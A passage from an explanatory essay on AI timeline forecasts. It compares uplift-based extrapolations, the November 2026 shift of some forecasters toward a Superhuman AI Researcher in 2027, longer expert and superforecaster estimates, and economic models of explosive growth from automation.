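where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that corresponds to the milestone, and T is the doubling time. Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The required level matters much less here than with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value the full model uses, adds less than four months. Today's level matters more. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in an internal survey. The same formula gives May 2029 if the true figure was 1.2 and autumn 2027 if it was 4.

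This is still an improvement, because researchers can measure today's uplift but not the horizon of an AI that doesn't exist yet. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* likewise treats current uplift as a question that evidence could settle. Its author would substantially shorten their timelines if the uplift proved much higher than they expect.

The Anthropic surveys implied a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

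The revenue method also combines extrapolation with judgment. Leading companies' revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the ECI, and the forecasters extended that relationship. But they expected revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, slower than Anthropic's recent tenfold growth, and they had to guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods and became somewhat more confident as a result. This agreement is weak support, because one person chose the settings for all three, and the update concedes that its authors may have leaned subconsciously toward their existing views. The differences among the authors, who worked on the same model with the same data, are a better guide to the uncertainty. Their August medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January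 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

In August the group also decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible. Anyone who expects governments or companies to slow development would therefore expect later dates than these.

### The November shift to 2027

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts more than anything else that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before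 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

They arrived at 2027 in several ways. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
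| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least trustworthy. It is the median of only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate, and hardly any of the runs with Kokotajlo's August settings did. The date therefore depends on unusual runs of a model that had just made a bad prediction. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason it had failed but reached no firm conclusion. Requiring the runs to match a smaller acceleration in May as well made the date later.

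The other methods are simpler, and most leave out any further speed-up from automation, which could make their dates too late. They aren't independent of each other, because they rely heavily on evidence from one company. The 1.7 also depends on METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. New data prompted the November shift, but its size depends on a judgment that outsiders can't fully check.

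thezvi agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought many people were correcting for having ignored earlier evidence. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects forecasts of this kind because AI's horizons on real work look so much shorter.

### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) came out in February, before the assessment of Anthropic. The model took about 15 hours to build and makes deliberately conservative assumptions, such as that AI approaches full automation of research but never reaches it.

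Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together that November. They mainly disagreed about whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed stock of chips and little new data. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, because the evidence doesn't show that such a feedback loop would last long. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI does the research.

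Comparing 2027 with 2040 exaggerates how far apart Kokotajlo and Erdil are, because the dates refer to different milestones. For the same event, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, Erdil gave a probability of about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. These estimates differ substantially, but both are high enough that planners would have to take the possibility seriously. Erdil also expects significant progress by 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

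The latest dates come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. The milestone was a commercial AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

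| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all AI research | 2027 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | by 2030 |
| METR's simpler model | 99% of AI research automated | about 2032 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | 2050 |

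The panel's milestone is much harder to reach than automated AI research. One hard-to-automate occupation is enough to delay it, and so is a working system that costs too much. The survey dates also refer to when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so they include the time it takes to convince people.

Those medians are also conditional on the event happening before 2100, which the median respondent thought 80% likely. Experts gave a median of 2050 and a 75th percentile of 2065. Someone who held all of these median views would think the event only 40% likely by 2050 and 50% likely by the late 2050s.

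The wording of a question alone can change a forecast by decades. AI Futures Project describes a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every possible task was 2047. The median date for machines that could fully automate every occupation was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive at about the same time as the first. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought through what they were forecasting.

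Different milestones explain only part of the disagreement, because the panel also expected slower progress on a shared measure. The median expert predicted an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted it by 2028. The record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, so the target was 2.4 doublings away. Even at seven months per doubling, AI would have reached it in autumn 2027. The 50% horizon of 40 hours reported in November 2026 suggests an 80% horizon of four to eight hours, so AI may already have reached the target. The experts' forecast of 2050 therefore partly reflects an expected slowdown that had not happened by that November.

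### When the milestone is economic growth

Some people define transformative AI by its effect on the economy, which doesn't correspond to any particular time horizon. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher for some time before the rest of the economy changed much.

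A common economic threshold is growth of 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate of around 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, count a year as explosive only if world output is at least 30% above its highest previous level, so a rebound from a crash doesn't qualify.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns several published predictions into growth scenarios. Its baseline is a historical trend of 2.07% a year.

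| Scenario | Growth per year | World output doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 2.07% | 34 years |
| Lowest AI estimate | 2.19% | 32 years |
| AI adds 7% to output over a decade | 2.74% | 26 years |
| Machines can replace all labor | 18% | 4.2 years |
| Intelligence explosion | 30% | 2.6 years |

The low and high scenarios differ mainly in how much human labor AI can replace. In most economic models, growth is limited because investment can add factories but not workers. If AI can do the workers' jobs, companies can add labor by buying more chips.

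Erdil and Besiroglu show why this could make growth accelerate. In a simplified version of their model,

output = A · K^β

K is capital (which now includes AI workers), A is the level of technology, and β is how strongly output responds to capital. Research raises A, but with diminishing returns. Estimates for the US economy by Bloom and colleagues imply that doubling research effort eventually multiplies A by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Doubling both capital and research therefore multiplies output by 2^(β + 0.32). If β is above 0.68, output more than doubles, which leaves more to invest, so the next doubling comes sooner.

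Another of their arguments needs no new technology at all. If AI workers are cheap enough, simply building more of them could produce 30% growth. The condition is

cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 · s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a cost of about $15,000 from the price of chips and a guess at how much computation the human brain performs. At that price, saving 20% of output is enough, which is normal for a rich country. But the result is sensitive to the cost. At $50,000 per worker, the economy would have to save 46% of its output, and at $150,000 it would have to save all of it.

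Rapid automation could also cause a temporary surge in economic growth. If it raised output tenfold within nine years, growth would average about 30% a year over that period, even if output then stopped growing.

The strongest objection is that any essential work still needing people would be a bottleneck for the whole economy, just as it limits the speed-up of a partly automated job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 2019 economic research that, for this reason, treats full automation as the condition for explosive growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) locates the bottleneck in physical work. In its model, people keep some jobs if at least one essential physical task can't be automated even with unlimited computing power.

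*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) replies that people directed by AI could do much of the physical work at first, and that the rewards for automating manual labor would be enormous. That makes a permanent bottleneck less likely, but explosive growth could still come several years after research is automated.

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) adds that productivity growth has been slowing in most industrialized countries and that new ideas are getting more expensive to find. This objection is weaker because the 0.32 in Erdil and Besiroglu's model already comes from data on ideas getting harder to find, and the model still predicts acceleration if AI can replace labor.

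Regulation could also prevent explosive growth, as could shortages of land or energy. Erdil and Besiroglu think the rules would have to hold worldwide and for a long time, despite strong incentives to break them. They give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century, but warn that their models go far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

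The change might also not show up in official statistics. When one sector becomes much more productive, its prices fall, and sectors that improve more slowly make up a larger share of spending, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Factories, robots and power stations could therefore multiply much faster than measured GDP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats physical output as a separate quantity for this reason, and a forecaster who picks an economic milestone should specify whether it refers to physical output or GDP.
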